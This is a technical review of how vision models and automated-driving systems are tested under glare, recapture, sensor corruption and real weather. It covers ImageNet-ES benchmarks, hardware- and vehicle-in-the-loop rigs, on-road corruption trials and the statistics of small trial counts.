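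The scores that Baek and colleagues published for each setting suggest a simpler explanation. The brightness of an image is proportional to

ISO × t / N²

where t is the exposure time and N is the f-number, which is higher for a smaller lens opening. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy at seven of the 27 test settings with the lamps on.

| ISO | Shutter speed | Aperture | Brightness relative to the darkest setting | Accuracy |
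|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1/1000 s | f/16 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 1/1000 s | f/16 | 8 | 33.5% |
| 250 | 1/60 s | f/9 | 53 | 78.1% |
| 16,000 | 1/1000 s | f/9 | 202 | 79.3% |
| 2,000 | 1/60 s | f/9 | 421 | 78.2% |
| 16,000 | 1/60 s | f/9 | 3,371 | 40.8% |
| 16,000 | 1/4 s | f/5 | 163,840 | 0.6% |

Accuracy depended mostly on brightness. Eight settings with a relative brightness between 50 and 425 all scored between 73.5% and 79.3%, although they reached that brightness in different ways. With the lamps on, auto exposure scored 34.4%, about the accuracy expected from the table for a picture ten times brighter or six times darker than that range. Auto exposure probably made the picture too bright or too dark, which exposure compensation, an ordinary camera control, could correct.

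The mistake may have occurred because the camera measured light across the entire frame, while the researchers kept only the part that showed the picture. At its original size, a picture of 500 by 375 pixels covers about 2% of a 4K television. If the researchers displayed the pictures at that size, the camera may have set the exposure mainly for the rest of the screen.

Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that heavily alter the training images in software. Its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, where the corruptions are also computed, but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on the recaptured pictures. Replacing half of the training pictures with recaptured ones, without AugMix or DeepAugment, raised accuracy on the recaptured test pictures from 49.6% to 55.8%. Some of that gain may be specific to ES-Studio, since the training and test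 photographs came from the same camera and room.

The researchers also tested programs meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, which a robot could use to notice that its view is poor. Two recent programs, ViM and ASH, were the worst at separating photographs the classifier would get right from those it would get wrong. An older method that uses only the classifier's confidence did better.

### Printed pictures and the Lens method

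The ImageNet-ES pictures were shown on a television, which emits its own light, so the room lamps had little effect on the photographs. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC and photographed them from 28 centimetres away. They varied the brightness and direction of the light from two lamps to create six lighting conditions, and again took five automatic and 27 manual shots of each picture under each condition. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

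They built it to test Lens, a method that chooses camera settings to suit the model. Lens takes a photograph at each candidate setting, runs the classifier on all of them and keeps the one with the most confident answer:

p* = argmax over p of [ max over c of P(c | x_p) ]

Here x_p is the photograph taken at setting p, and P(c | x_p) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c. Suppose three settings give "toucan" at 40%, "toucan" at 85% and "pelican" at 60%. Lens keeps the second photograph and outputs "toucan". It needs no labels or extra training, but Baek and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if a bad photograph produces a confident wrong answer.

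Across 12 classifiers, Lens averaged 59.8% accuracy on the printed pictures, compared with 34.2% for auto exposure. But one fixed setting, chosen afterwards for its overall accuracy on both datasets, averaged 58.3%. Most of Lens's advantage over auto exposure could therefore be achieved without adapting to each picture.

Speed is another limit, because taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres. Using only the 18 fastest settings cuts the time to 0.16 seconds. This did not reduce accuracy on the television pictures, but on the prints it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a small classifier, from 34.6% to 25.1%.

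*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) has since applied sensor control to vision-language models, and *Resource-Adaptivity Beyond the Model* has applied it to compressed models for small devices. It therefore matters whether sensor control's advantage over auto exposure is real or comes from how the pictures were photographed.

### Repeating the test with other prints and another camera

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the advantage in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*. They chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random, reprinted them on vinyl paper, and photographed the prints in their own darkroom with a different camera and a studio lamp at five brightness levels. They kept the same 27 manual settings and 12 classifiers.

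The full printing procedure for ImageNet-ES-Diverse is not public, so Yuan and colleagues reconstructed it from the published description and the released photographs. They then varied the print size and the camera's zoom. The first row of the table shows the released photographs of the same 20 pictures. The widths are for a typical picture, which is 500 pixels wide.

| Set-up | Width of print | Width of crop (pixels) | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting for each picture |
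|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released photographs | Not reported | 278 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 21 mm | 310 | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 21 mm | 840 | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 130 mm | 1,925 | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 130 mm | 5,185 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

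Lens led by more than 20 points on the released photographs but fell slightly behind auto exposure in all four new set-ups. With the same pictures, lamp settings and classifiers, changing print size and zoom alone moved the accuracy of auto exposure from 53.9% to 87.6%. A tester who saw results from only one set-up might mistake an effect of the print for a property of the classifiers.

Enlarging the print raised accuracy with auto exposure by 32 points, while zooming in on the small print raised it by only 7. At the printer's resolution of 600 dots per inch, each image pixel gets one dot in the small print and about six by six dots in the large one. Printers mix most colours from patterns of several dots, so the small print has probably lost fine detail that zooming can't recover.

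The new results show that a lead of 20 points can vanish when someone else prints and photographs the same pictures. The differences between auto exposure and Lens, 0.6 to 1.6 points, are too small to show that auto exposure is better, since with 20 pictures a single picture changes a classifier's score by 5 points. Lens also remained ahead for four or five of the 12 classifiers in each set-up, mostly older designs.

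### Real objects

All these set-ups photograph flat pictures. The sun in a printed photograph is no brighter than white paper, so it can't cause flare as the real sun does. A lamp lights the whole sheet and can't make the pictured objects cast shadows. Yuan and colleagues therefore tried four real objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, against black cloth. They lit them from the front, from behind or with weak reflected light, and used 288 manual settings.

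Auto exposure averaged 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. With four objects and three kinds of light, each classifier had only 12 cases, so the gap is about one and a third cases per classifier. The pilot is too small to rank the two methods, but Lens did not show the large advantage here that it had on the released photographs. If Lens chose among all 288 settings, it had many more chances than before to find a confident wrong answer.

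Choosing the best setting for each object and classifier would have given 97.9%. Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that better sensor control could still bring large gains. The figure is probably too optimistic, because it counts a case as a success if any one of 288 photographs gives the right answer. A classifier with a 1% chance of guessing correctly from each photograph, independently of the others, would get at least one right in 94% of cases. Photographs of the same object are far from independent, so luck contributes less than this, but a controller that can't see the labels couldn't identify the lucky guesses.

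### Why auto exposure did so badly at first

Lens scored 49.0% on the released photographs and 52.3% in the most similar new set-up, which used small prints and a wide view. Auto exposure nearly doubled, from 28.4% to 53.9%. So the main question is why auto exposure did so badly in the original test. Yuan and colleagues offer four possible explanations but say they can't tell from their experiments which are correct.

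The released photographs have lost more fine detail than the new ones, perhaps through printing, poor focus or resizing. This could make the pictures harder to recognise and affect which photograph produces the most confident answer. But blur from the print would presumably harm Lens as well, and Lens scored almost the same in both tests.

Another possible cause is the metering area, the part of the frame the camera uses to measure light. When a small picture is on a large white page, the camera may set an exposure that suits the page and leaves the picture too dark. The released auto-exposure photographs do often look dark. But auto exposure did much better in the most similar new test, even though both cameras measured light across the whole frame and the picture covered about 0.3% of it, compared with 0.2% in the original test. Metering can be the main cause only if the two cameras weight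 parts of the frame differently, or if something else in view distorted the first camera's light reading.

The camera is therefore a plausible cause. Manufacturers use different rules to measure light, choose the ISO and process the finished image, and Baek and colleagues had warned in 2024 that another camera could give different images at the same settings. The lighting is the last possible cause. Yuan and colleagues found no clear evidence that the original lighting was harder, but nobody matched the two tests in lux.

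The original team could settle much of this by releasing the uncropped photographs. Camera files normally record the automatic exposure, so anyone could compare it with the manual settings that worked.

*Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a tester's auto-exposure setup matters outdoors. The team recorded 59 routes, mostly through snowy forest, while their cameras cycled through six exposure times. Software then picked a suitable frame and brightened or darkened it to match any exposure time that a method required. This let the team test eight exposure methods on the same recordings with a SLAM program.

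A simple method that aims for an average brightness of 50% had a lower position error than three of the four published alternatives. The fourth, a learned controller, had an error of 18.4%, against 18.8% for the simple method. But the SLAM program kept track of its position throughout 31 routes with the simple method, 27 with the learned controller and 40 with a fixed exposure. Raising the simple method's brightness target to 70% cut the number of fully tracked routes from 31 to 23, because the snow became too bright. A new method can therefore look good merely because the auto exposure it is compared with has the wrong brightness target for the scene.

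### What to report

These results suggest what another laboratory needs to know before it can repeat a recapture test or judge its results.

| Item | What to report | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Print size | Width in millimetres, source pixels per millimetre, printer and paper | Fine detail, before the camera sees the picture |
| Framing | Camera distance, focal length and the share of the frame that the picture fills | Detail in the crop and the effect of the surroundings on exposure |
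| Metering area | The area measured, what surrounds the picture and the exposure chosen | Whether auto exposure suits the picture or the page |
| Focus | Automatic or manual, and the sharpness of a printed test chart | Blur that a reader might blame on the light |
| Cropping | How the tester drew the crop, and its size before and after resizing | Detail, and how much of the margin the model sees |

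Cui and colleagues report some of this. They printed their pages at 1,200 dots per inch on A3 or A4 paper, depending on the size of the original. For a screen, the tester should give the model, the brightness and the size of the displayed picture. As in a staged test, the tester should also give the light level in lux, here measured at the surface of the print.

The test also needs two baseline scores, one on the original files and one on pictures recaptured in good light with a well-chosen exposure. Suppose a model scores 91% on the files, 85% on the clean recaptures and 70% when a lamp shines into the camera. Printing and photographing the pictures lowered the score by 6 points, and the lamp lowered it by another 15. Without the clean recaptures, a reader would attribute the whole 21-point drop to the lamp.

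A test that compares ways of choosing the exposure should include the fixed setting that worked best on other pictures, and auto exposure that measures light from the picture itself. Repeating a small part of the test with a larger print takes little extra work. If the methods rank differently on the larger print, the tester can't yet tell which would work better on real scenes.

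## Hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop testing

A detector that works well in glare on a laboratory computer may still fail on a car's computer, which may run a compressed version of the model, share its processor with other programs and discard frames that arrive late. Hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) tests cover these effects because they use the deployed hardware. Engineers use the term loosely, however. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to experiments with complete cars, and even test-bench setups called HiL can include quite different parts of the camera.

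### Replay, injection and monitors

The simplest arrangement replays recorded sensor data on the deployed computer as if the sensors had just produced it. Testers can use it to check whether the software processes data fast enough and how it reacts to computed corruptions. The recording already includes the effects of the lens, the sensor and the exposure control, and those of the image signal processor (ISP) unless the tester saved raw readings, so replay can't show how the camera would have responded to a brighter sun.

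A second arrangement feeds artificial readings into the electronics behind the sensor. In *Autonomous Driving Monocular Camera Calibration Based on Camera Raw Data Injection*, for example, the lens and image sensor are virtual, but the board that processes the images is real. The image signal processor (ISP) also runs if it comes after the injection point. *Systematic Hardware Integration Testing for Smart Video-based Medical Device Prototypes* (2025) uses this method to develop an ISP and a neural-network chip together for a camera that works inside the body.

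Injecting images into a car's computer is difficult because the computer constantly checks its camera. According to *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation*, a page by the test-equipment maker NI, the computer reads counters and sensor settings embedded in each image. The rig has to imitate these in real time, or the computer switches to a fail-safe mode. In a glare test, the rig also has to respond to the computer's exposure commands. A simulator that stores the true brightness of the scene can do this, but a recording has already lost any detail in saturated areas.

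The third arrangement points a real camera at a monitor. *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems* (2021) describes a setup with a Mobileye camera, a driver-assistance device that detects lanes, vehicles and signs. The researchers fixed the camera close enough for the picture to fill its view, calibrated it with an image from the manufacturer, and kept stray reflections off the screen. They recommend a screen with a refresh rate at least twice the camera's frame rate.

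In a monitor test, the camera views a screen, so the test includes the camera's noise and distortion without having to model them. *The TinyV3RSE Hardware-in-the-Loop Vision-Based Navigation Facility*, which tests cameras for spacecraft, gives this as a main reason for the method but warns that the set-up needs meticulous calibration. A lens between the camera and the screen makes the picture appear infinitely far away, as a planet would. *CORTO*, a program that renders images for the same facility, produced pictures that matched the camera's photographs in shape but not in brightness.

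The monitor's limited brightness is the main weakness of this arrangement for glare tests. dSPACE, another maker of test equipment, also lists monitors' limited contrast as a problem. A typical monitor's white is about 1,000 times as bright as its black, a range of 60 decibels, whereas a good car camera can record a range of 120 decibels. A sun shown on the monitor is a white patch that causes almost no flare. A tester can put a real lamp beside the monitor, but has to shade the screen from it, because light falling on the screen would wash out the dark parts of the picture.

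The table summarises what each arrangement includes.

| Part of the chain | Recorded data replayed | Frames injected behind the sensor | Camera facing a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light from the scene | Fixed by the recording | Simulated or recorded | Limited to the monitor's range |
| Lens | Fixed by the recording | Simulated or recorded | Real, but facing a nearby screen |
| Sensor and exposure | Fixed by the recording | Simulated or recorded | Real |
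| ISP | Fixed, unless the recording holds raw readings | Real, if it sits behind the injection point | Real |
| Deployed computer | Real | Real | Real |

*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) offers a way to report such differences. It classifies every element of a test bench, such as the camera, the vehicle's motion and the scenery, as simulated, emulated or real, which is far more informative than the label "HiL".

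Injection and monitor tests can both run as closed loops. The thesis *Modeling, Simulation, and Injection of Camera Images/Video to Automotive Embedded ECU* lists four parts of a closed-loop bench: a real-time simulation, a computer that simulates the sensors, an interface unit and the vehicle computer under test. The simulation moves the car, the sensor computer draws the new view, and the interface unit passes it to the vehicle computer, whose steering and braking commands return to the simulation.

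Every step in this loop takes time, and the bench can add delays the real car wouldn't have. The Mobileye study cites an earlier report that such delays can make a lane-keeping program steer from side to side. The clocks also need checking, since the study's two clocks drifted about 31 milliseconds apart over 30 minutes. After correcting for the drift, the researchers could time each of 408 sign detections to within 3 milliseconds.

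A HiL bench can also test faults that no single image would reveal. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a rig that delays sensor data, drops frames that arrive too late, and shifts the recorded position of a sensor so that camera and LiDAR no longer line up. The rig can also flip bits in the processors. Combining late frames with glare would be a useful test, since a system with a poor view depends more on the next frame.

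### Saving the image before and after the ISP

When a system misses a stop sign in glare, the finished image doesn't show whether the sensor or the image signal processor (ISP) lost the sign. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, divides the imaging chain into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation (mainly the ISP) and the application. The application also sends commands back to the sensor and the ISP, so one overexposed frame can change how the camera takes the next.

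The researchers built a testbed that gives access to these layers, using about $70 of parts, including a Raspberry Pi (a small computer) and a wide-angle camera. It saves both the raw readings and the finished image from a single exposure, so a tester can run a detector on each. If the detector finds the sign only in the raw version, the ISP is probably at fault. If it finds the sign only in the finished image, the result is harder to interpret, because detectors usually learn from finished images and may do worse on raw ones for that reason alone.

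To demonstrate the testbed, Kühr and colleagues placed a stop sign 10 metres from the camera and aimed a laser into the camera from just below the sign. Without the laser, the detector found the sign with a confidence of 0.9996. With the laser on, it missed the sign and labelled a building as a train. After the camera's high-dynamic-range (HDR) mode was switched on, the detector found the sign again, with a confidence of 0.99, but still labelled the building as a train.

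The red laser mostly saturated the red channel, which left some detail in green and blue. White sunlight can saturate all three channels, so HDR might help less against the sun. The camera's HDR images also have half the width and height of its normal ones, so the two settings may have differed in more than dynamic range. The result comes from one scene with one light, and the testbed is more useful than the result. A team could repeat the experiment with a white lamp in an afternoon.

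### Putting a real vehicle in the loop

A bench with only a camera and a computer leaves out the brakes, the steering and the car's weight. Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2026), in *From Code to Road*, took the wheels off a Volkswagen ID. Buzz and connected the car to a dynamometer, a machine that resists the axles as a road would. The car accelerates, brakes and steers in place while a simulator moves its digital twin through a virtual town. The car's camera can film the simulation on a screen or real objects in front of the car, or the simulator can send artificial images straight to the computer.

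The set-up shows how a simulation can hide timing problems. During software development, the simulator pauses until every calculation has finished, so a slow program drives as well as a fast one. It doesn't pause for the physical camera. Wu and colleagues list further delays that appear only when the whole car is tested, caused by its internal network, the scheduling of its programs and the slow response of its brakes and steering.

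Independent testers often have no access to a complete car's electronics. *Testing and Validation of the Vehicle Front Camera Verification Method* describes a test that works without this access, by projecting a simulated scene in front of the car and checking whether the car turns off its high beam. The test needs no help from the manufacturer, but ambient light can affect the result.

A car can also drive on real ground while its software receives artificial data. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration* describes disconnecting all of the car's sensor feeds and replacing them. This makes dangerous scenes safe to test, but it loses everything the real sensors would have added to the data. The alternative is to keep the real data and alter only part of it.

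*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared these options on a small model car with two driving programs. One was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other used LiDAR to find obstacles and planned a path around them. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Program and track | Real driving | Simulation only | Real car, artificial sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real data |
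|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering network, obstacles at a turn | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR program, obstacles at a turn | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Steering network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

Simulation failed one program that worked in reality and passed two that didn't. Tests using a real car with artificial sensor data were little more accurate. When the researchers gave the LiDAR program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed every run in simulation and in reality, which shows that perception had caused its failures.

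Results with virtual objects added to real data matched those from real driving in all three rows. Each row has only a few runs, and a close match is unsurprising when most of every image is real. The result supports altering live data instead of replacing it, but the virtual objects were solid obstacles, so it doesn't show that computed glare has the same effect as real glare.

### Seventy-two corruptions on a public street

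In their 2026 street tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues altered the live data of a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They collected 72 computed corruptions, 41 for cameras and 31 for LiDAR, and tested them offline, on the car's hardware, and on the road. The test street is 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the right-hand lane.

Like the model car, the car had one driving program that used a camera and one that used LiDAR. The camera program is a steering network based on DAVE-2, which the researchers trained on 292,000 images from the same street. The LiDAR program, Autoware Mini, removes the ground from the point cloud, groups the remaining points into objects and plans a path around them. It doesn't use a trained network for perception.

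For the offline tests, the researchers corrupted a 128-second recording made in cloudy weather. They measured how much each corruption changed the network's steering and what share of the LiDAR program's original detections remained. They compared each program's output with its own output on clean data, so a change did not necessarily mean worse driving.

The HiL stage replayed recordings on the car's computers and added the corruptions as the data arrived. It tested whether the corruption software was fast enough for the road, not how well the car would drive. With 30 images and five point clouds a second, the software had 33 milliseconds for each image and 200 for each point cloud.

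Five camera corruptions were too slow, including fog, at 288 milliseconds an image, and rain, at 40. The road tests therefore left out camera fog and rain, although raindrops, snow and smoke were fast enough. Two detailed models of snow for LiDAR took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud. Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced such models with a simpler one, in which a point at distance d survives with probability

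P(d) = e^(−αd)

where α sets the severity. At an α of 0.02 per metre, 82% of points survive at 10 metres and 37% at 50. The program also adds false points near the car to imitate reflections from snow or droplets. It took about 2 milliseconds, but it is a rougher copy of real weather. The need for speed thus affected both which conditions reached the road and how realistic they were.

### Results on the road

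The corruptions on the street were generated in software, so the lens stayed clean and the camera's exposure did not react to the added glare. The car drove at 20 km/h. The researchers started each corruption at its highest severity and moved to a lower one only if the car failed.

Of the 36 camera corruptions that were fast enough, 15 caused at least one failure. The table lists some examples. Its second column is the root-mean-square change in steering, averaged over the five severities and converted to degrees of steering-wheel angle.

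| Camera corruption | Change in steering, offline | Highest level completed on the road | Failure above that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 93° | 1 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Sun glare | 65° | 2 | Steered too little in a turn |
| Raindrops | 51° | 5 | None |
| Histogram equalisation | 46° | 5 | None |
| JPEG compression | 34° | 2 | Steered too much |
| Frosted glass | 27° | 2 | Steered too much |
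| Snow | 26° | 5 | None |
| Pixelation | 18° | 4 | Steered too much |

In offline tests, raindrops changed the steering more than JPEG compression did, yet the car completed the route with raindrops at full strength and failed at three levels of compression. Frosted glass and snow changed the steering by almost the same amount offline but had opposite results on the road.

The LiDAR results include similar reversals. Randomly thinning the point cloud removed 26% of detections offline, but the car completed its route at the highest severity. Impulse noise removed less than 4%, but the car failed at all three severities. Most LiDAR failures were collisions with parked cars.

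### How well offline results predicted road results

Lambertenghi and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the offline and road results for each combination of corruption and severity. The correlation is 1 when two measures rank the cases in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Offline measure | Road measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: mean squared steering change | Failure rate | 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.64 |
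| Camera: mean squared steering change | Jerkiness of steering | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.71 |
| LiDAR: share of detections lost | Failure rate | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| LiDAR: error in object position | Failure rate | 0.19 | −0.06 to 0.43 |

The correlation for cameras is moderate, but strong enough to help decide which corruptions to test first on the road. For LiDAR, the number of lost detections was less useful for this purpose, and errors in object position may not help at all.

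The five combinations that changed steering most offline included none of the five with the highest failure rates on the road. The five that lost the most LiDAR detections offline included two of them.

The lack of overlap for the camera is probably less serious than it sounds. With 119 road runs in total, the car probably drove most combinations only once, so each of those had a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. The published outcomes include 36 failed camera combinations, which would all tie for worst. Even if the five worst offline cases were all among those 36, a random pick of five from the 36 would include none of them about 45% of the time. The reversals in the table above are better evidence that offline tests can mislead.

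### Why small offline errors can cause crashes

On the road, unlike in an offline test, steering errors move the car, and small errors in the same direction add up. The network then has to steer from positions that its training data may not include.

The offline score can't distinguish these errors from harmless ones, because

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance

Suppose a corruption makes the network steer 6 degrees too far left in every frame. If nothing corrects it, the car drifts sideways by about

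y = δs² / 2rw

where δ is the steering-wheel error in radians, s the distance travelled, r the steering ratio and w the wheelbase. With a typical ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the car is half a metre off its path after 20 metres and 2 metres off after 40. An error that alternates between 6 degrees left and 6 degrees right has the same mean squared error but leaves the car almost exactly on its path.

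Where an error occurs also matters. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that failures clustered at a few points on the street, mainly the start, a stretch in the middle and a spot near the end. An offline average gives a second on an empty straight the same weight as a second in a curve beside a parked car. Feedback can also help, since a network that detects the car drifting may steer back. This may be how the car got through the raindrops.

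Brief gaps in detection seem to have been the LiDAR program's main problem. The researchers saw parked cars vanish and reappear between one point cloud and the next, which made the planner keep changing its path. In the runs that the car completed, the program detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 metres, but this figure does not show how the misses were distributed. At 20 km/h, the car travels 1.1 metres between point clouds. Six misses scattered over 100 point clouds may do little harm, but six in a row leave the planner without the obstacle for 6.7 metres. The figure also excludes the failed runs, where the gaps were probably worse.

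Delay is another possible cause, and the test itself adds some. Adding noise to the points on nearby objects took about 110 milliseconds, during which the car moved 0.6 metres. Two corruptions of this kind caused collisions at every severity, although they removed less than 7% of detections offline. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because deleting regions of the point cloud took just as long and the car completed its route. A run with the same delay and no corruption would show how much the delay contributed.

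### Real mud, raindrops, sun and wet road

The researchers also trained a second version of the steering network, doubling the training data by adding a copy of each image with a random corruption and severity. They then tested both versions along the whole street on a wet road, into sun glare, and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, with three runs per version in each condition. These degradations were real and affected the camera itself.

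| Condition | Trained with corruptions | Original network | How far the original got in its failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed | – |
| Wet road | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 42% and 62% |
| Mud | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 43 to 60% |
| Raindrops | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 35 to 61% |
| Sun glare | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 13%, 14% and 67% |

In the four bad conditions, the version trained with corruptions completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The researchers also alternated between the two versions, so a gradual change in the light should have affected both about equally. The added images contained no real mud or glare, so computed corruptions can be useful for training even if they are crude.

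The result is much weaker as evidence that the new version is safe, because a version with a high failure rate could still succeed three times in a condition. All the runs took place on the street where both versions had trained, although in a different season. Nobody measured the amount of mud or the strength of the sun, so another team couldn't reproduce the severity. The new version also followed its path more closely in normal conditions, which suggests that some of the gain came simply from more training. Testing a version trained for equally long on clean images would show how much.

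These runs also allow a rough check of the computed corruptions. Real sun glare stopped the original network, as did computed sun glare at its three highest levels. Real raindrops stopped it in all three runs, but computed raindrops did not, even at full strength. The two raindrop tests are not directly comparable, because the computed drops were tested on a shorter route that began 70 metres further along the street. However, the route may not explain the difference, since the runs with real raindrops ended roughly 160 to 275 metres from the start of the street, on a stretch that the shorter route probably also covered. Real drops bend light, sit far out of focus and can upset the camera's exposure, and the software may have copied these effects poorly. Spraying the windscreen and driving the shorter route again would help show whether the route matters.

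## How many trials to run and which controls to include

Staging glare, occlusion or reflections in front of a real machine is slow, so testers often stop after a handful of runs. In *PhAIL*, a benchmark for real robots, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 papers on robots controlled by large models that take images and instructions. The studies typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported a confidence interval. So few trials can support some claims, but usually weaker ones than readers assume.

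### What a string of successes can show

Suppose a robot has a true success rate of p and its trials are independent. It then succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. By convention, the tester looks for the value of p at which an unbroken string of successes would have had only a 5% chance:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

After three successes in three runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 37%, because a robot that succeeds only 37% of the time would still pass all three runs one time in twenty.

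| Successes without a failure | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 28 | 89.9% |
| 29 | 90.2% |
| 299 | 99.0% |

At 95% confidence, a perfect score shows only that the success rate is at least 37% in the three-run conditions of Lambertenghi and colleagues, and at least 55% in the five-trial conditions of Wang and colleagues. Showing a rate of at least 90% takes 29 straight successes, or 46 trials if one fails. Showing at least 99% takes 299 straight successes. The highest failure rate compatible with n straight successes is about 3/n.

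When a robot succeeds only some of the time, the tester needs a two-sided confidence interval. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and 100 trials leave about 10 points. Arkhangelskiy calculates that getting within 5 points takes about 380 trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be noise. It also recommends exact or Wilson intervals for rates near 0 or 100%, where the usual textbook formula is unreliable. After ten successes in ten trials, that formula gives an uncertainty of zero, while the Wilson interval in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) runs from 72 to 100%.

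The tester should fix the number of trials in advance. If there is no real difference, someone who checks the results after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant difference will still report one about 14% of the time, instead of 5%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that lets the tester check after every trial and corrects for the repeated checks. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier methods, and it can compare two robots or one robot under two conditions. But it uses only the total successes for each robot or condition, so matching the trials doesn't improve it.

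### Why matched pairs need fewer trials

Pairing each degraded trial with a clean trial of the same scene reduces the number of trials needed, because neither condition can end up with more of the hard scenes by chance.

Here are invented results for a robot that attempts 40 scenes, each once clean and once with glare:

| | Succeeds in glare | Fails in glare |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds when clean** | 24 | 9 |
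| **Fails when clean** | 1 | 6 |

The robot fails in 7 clean runs and 15 degraded ones. In 30 scenes the outcome was the same both times, so these give no evidence about which condition is harder. The evidence comes from the other ten. If glare made no difference, each of those ten would be equally likely to fail only in glare or only when clean, like a coin toss. The chance that at least nine of the ten fall on the glare side is

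(10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 11/1,024, or about 1.1%

This is the exact sign test. A tester who had not predicted the direction beforehand should double the figure to 2.1%.

If the tester had used 40 scenes for the clean runs and 40 different ones for the glare runs, with the same 7 and 15 failures, the standard exact test for separate groups (Fisher's test) would give a two-sided p-value of 7.8%. Most researchers would not accept that as evidence of a difference. Separate groups would need about 72 clean and 72 degraded trials to match the precision of the 40 pairs. Pairing reduces the number of trials needed only when scenes that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other.

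The sign test also requires at least six changed outcomes to give a two-sided p-value below 5%, even if all of them are failures in glare. If the robot rarely fails, the tester will need many scenes to get six.

The same test can compare two policies, the programs that choose a robot's movements. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) reports running a new kind of policy and a baseline once each on 1,506 simulated tasks. Among tasks with an altered camera position, one version of the new policy completed 71 that its baseline failed, and the reverse happened on 9. Chance alone would almost never produce such a split. For a second version, the counts were 31 and 28, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 80% of the time.

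Small effects take many trials to detect, even when the trials are paired. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a difference of 5 points takes 600 to 1,500 pairs. The number depends on how often the two outcomes in a pair differ. The standard formula gives about 625 pairs if the outcomes differ in a fifth of them and about 1,570 if they differ in half.

Simulation can replace some physical trials, as *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one such method saves up to a quarter of the physical trials when real and simulated outcomes agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. Simulated images of glare often differ from real ones, so a tester should measure how closely the outcomes agree before planning on fewer physical trials.

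### Repeats of the same layout

These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs on the same layout are not independent. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two shirt-folding policies five times on each of five starting layouts. Both policies succeeded every time on three layouts and mostly failed on a fourth. If the layout completely determined the outcome, 15 runs on five layouts would provide no more information than five runs. Fifteen successes would then support a success rate of at least 55%, rather than the 82% supported by 15 independent successes.

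A bootstrap can take this into account. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the real results to simulate repeats of the experiment. Suppose a robot makes three clean runs and three runs with glare on each of five layouts. It succeeds in every clean run. With glare, it succeeds in every run on three layouts and fails in every run on the other two, so its average success rate drops by 40 percentage points.

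The tester draws five layouts at random from the five, allowing repeats, and includes all of a layout's runs each time that layout comes up. The tester then calculates the average drop, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval, which here runs from 0 to 80 points. Drawing the 15 pairs of runs separately, as if they were independent, would give an interval of 13 to 67 points and wrongly rule out the possibility that glare had no effect.

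*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* used this method with 20,000 repetitions. It drew the same layouts for every condition, which preserves the pairing.

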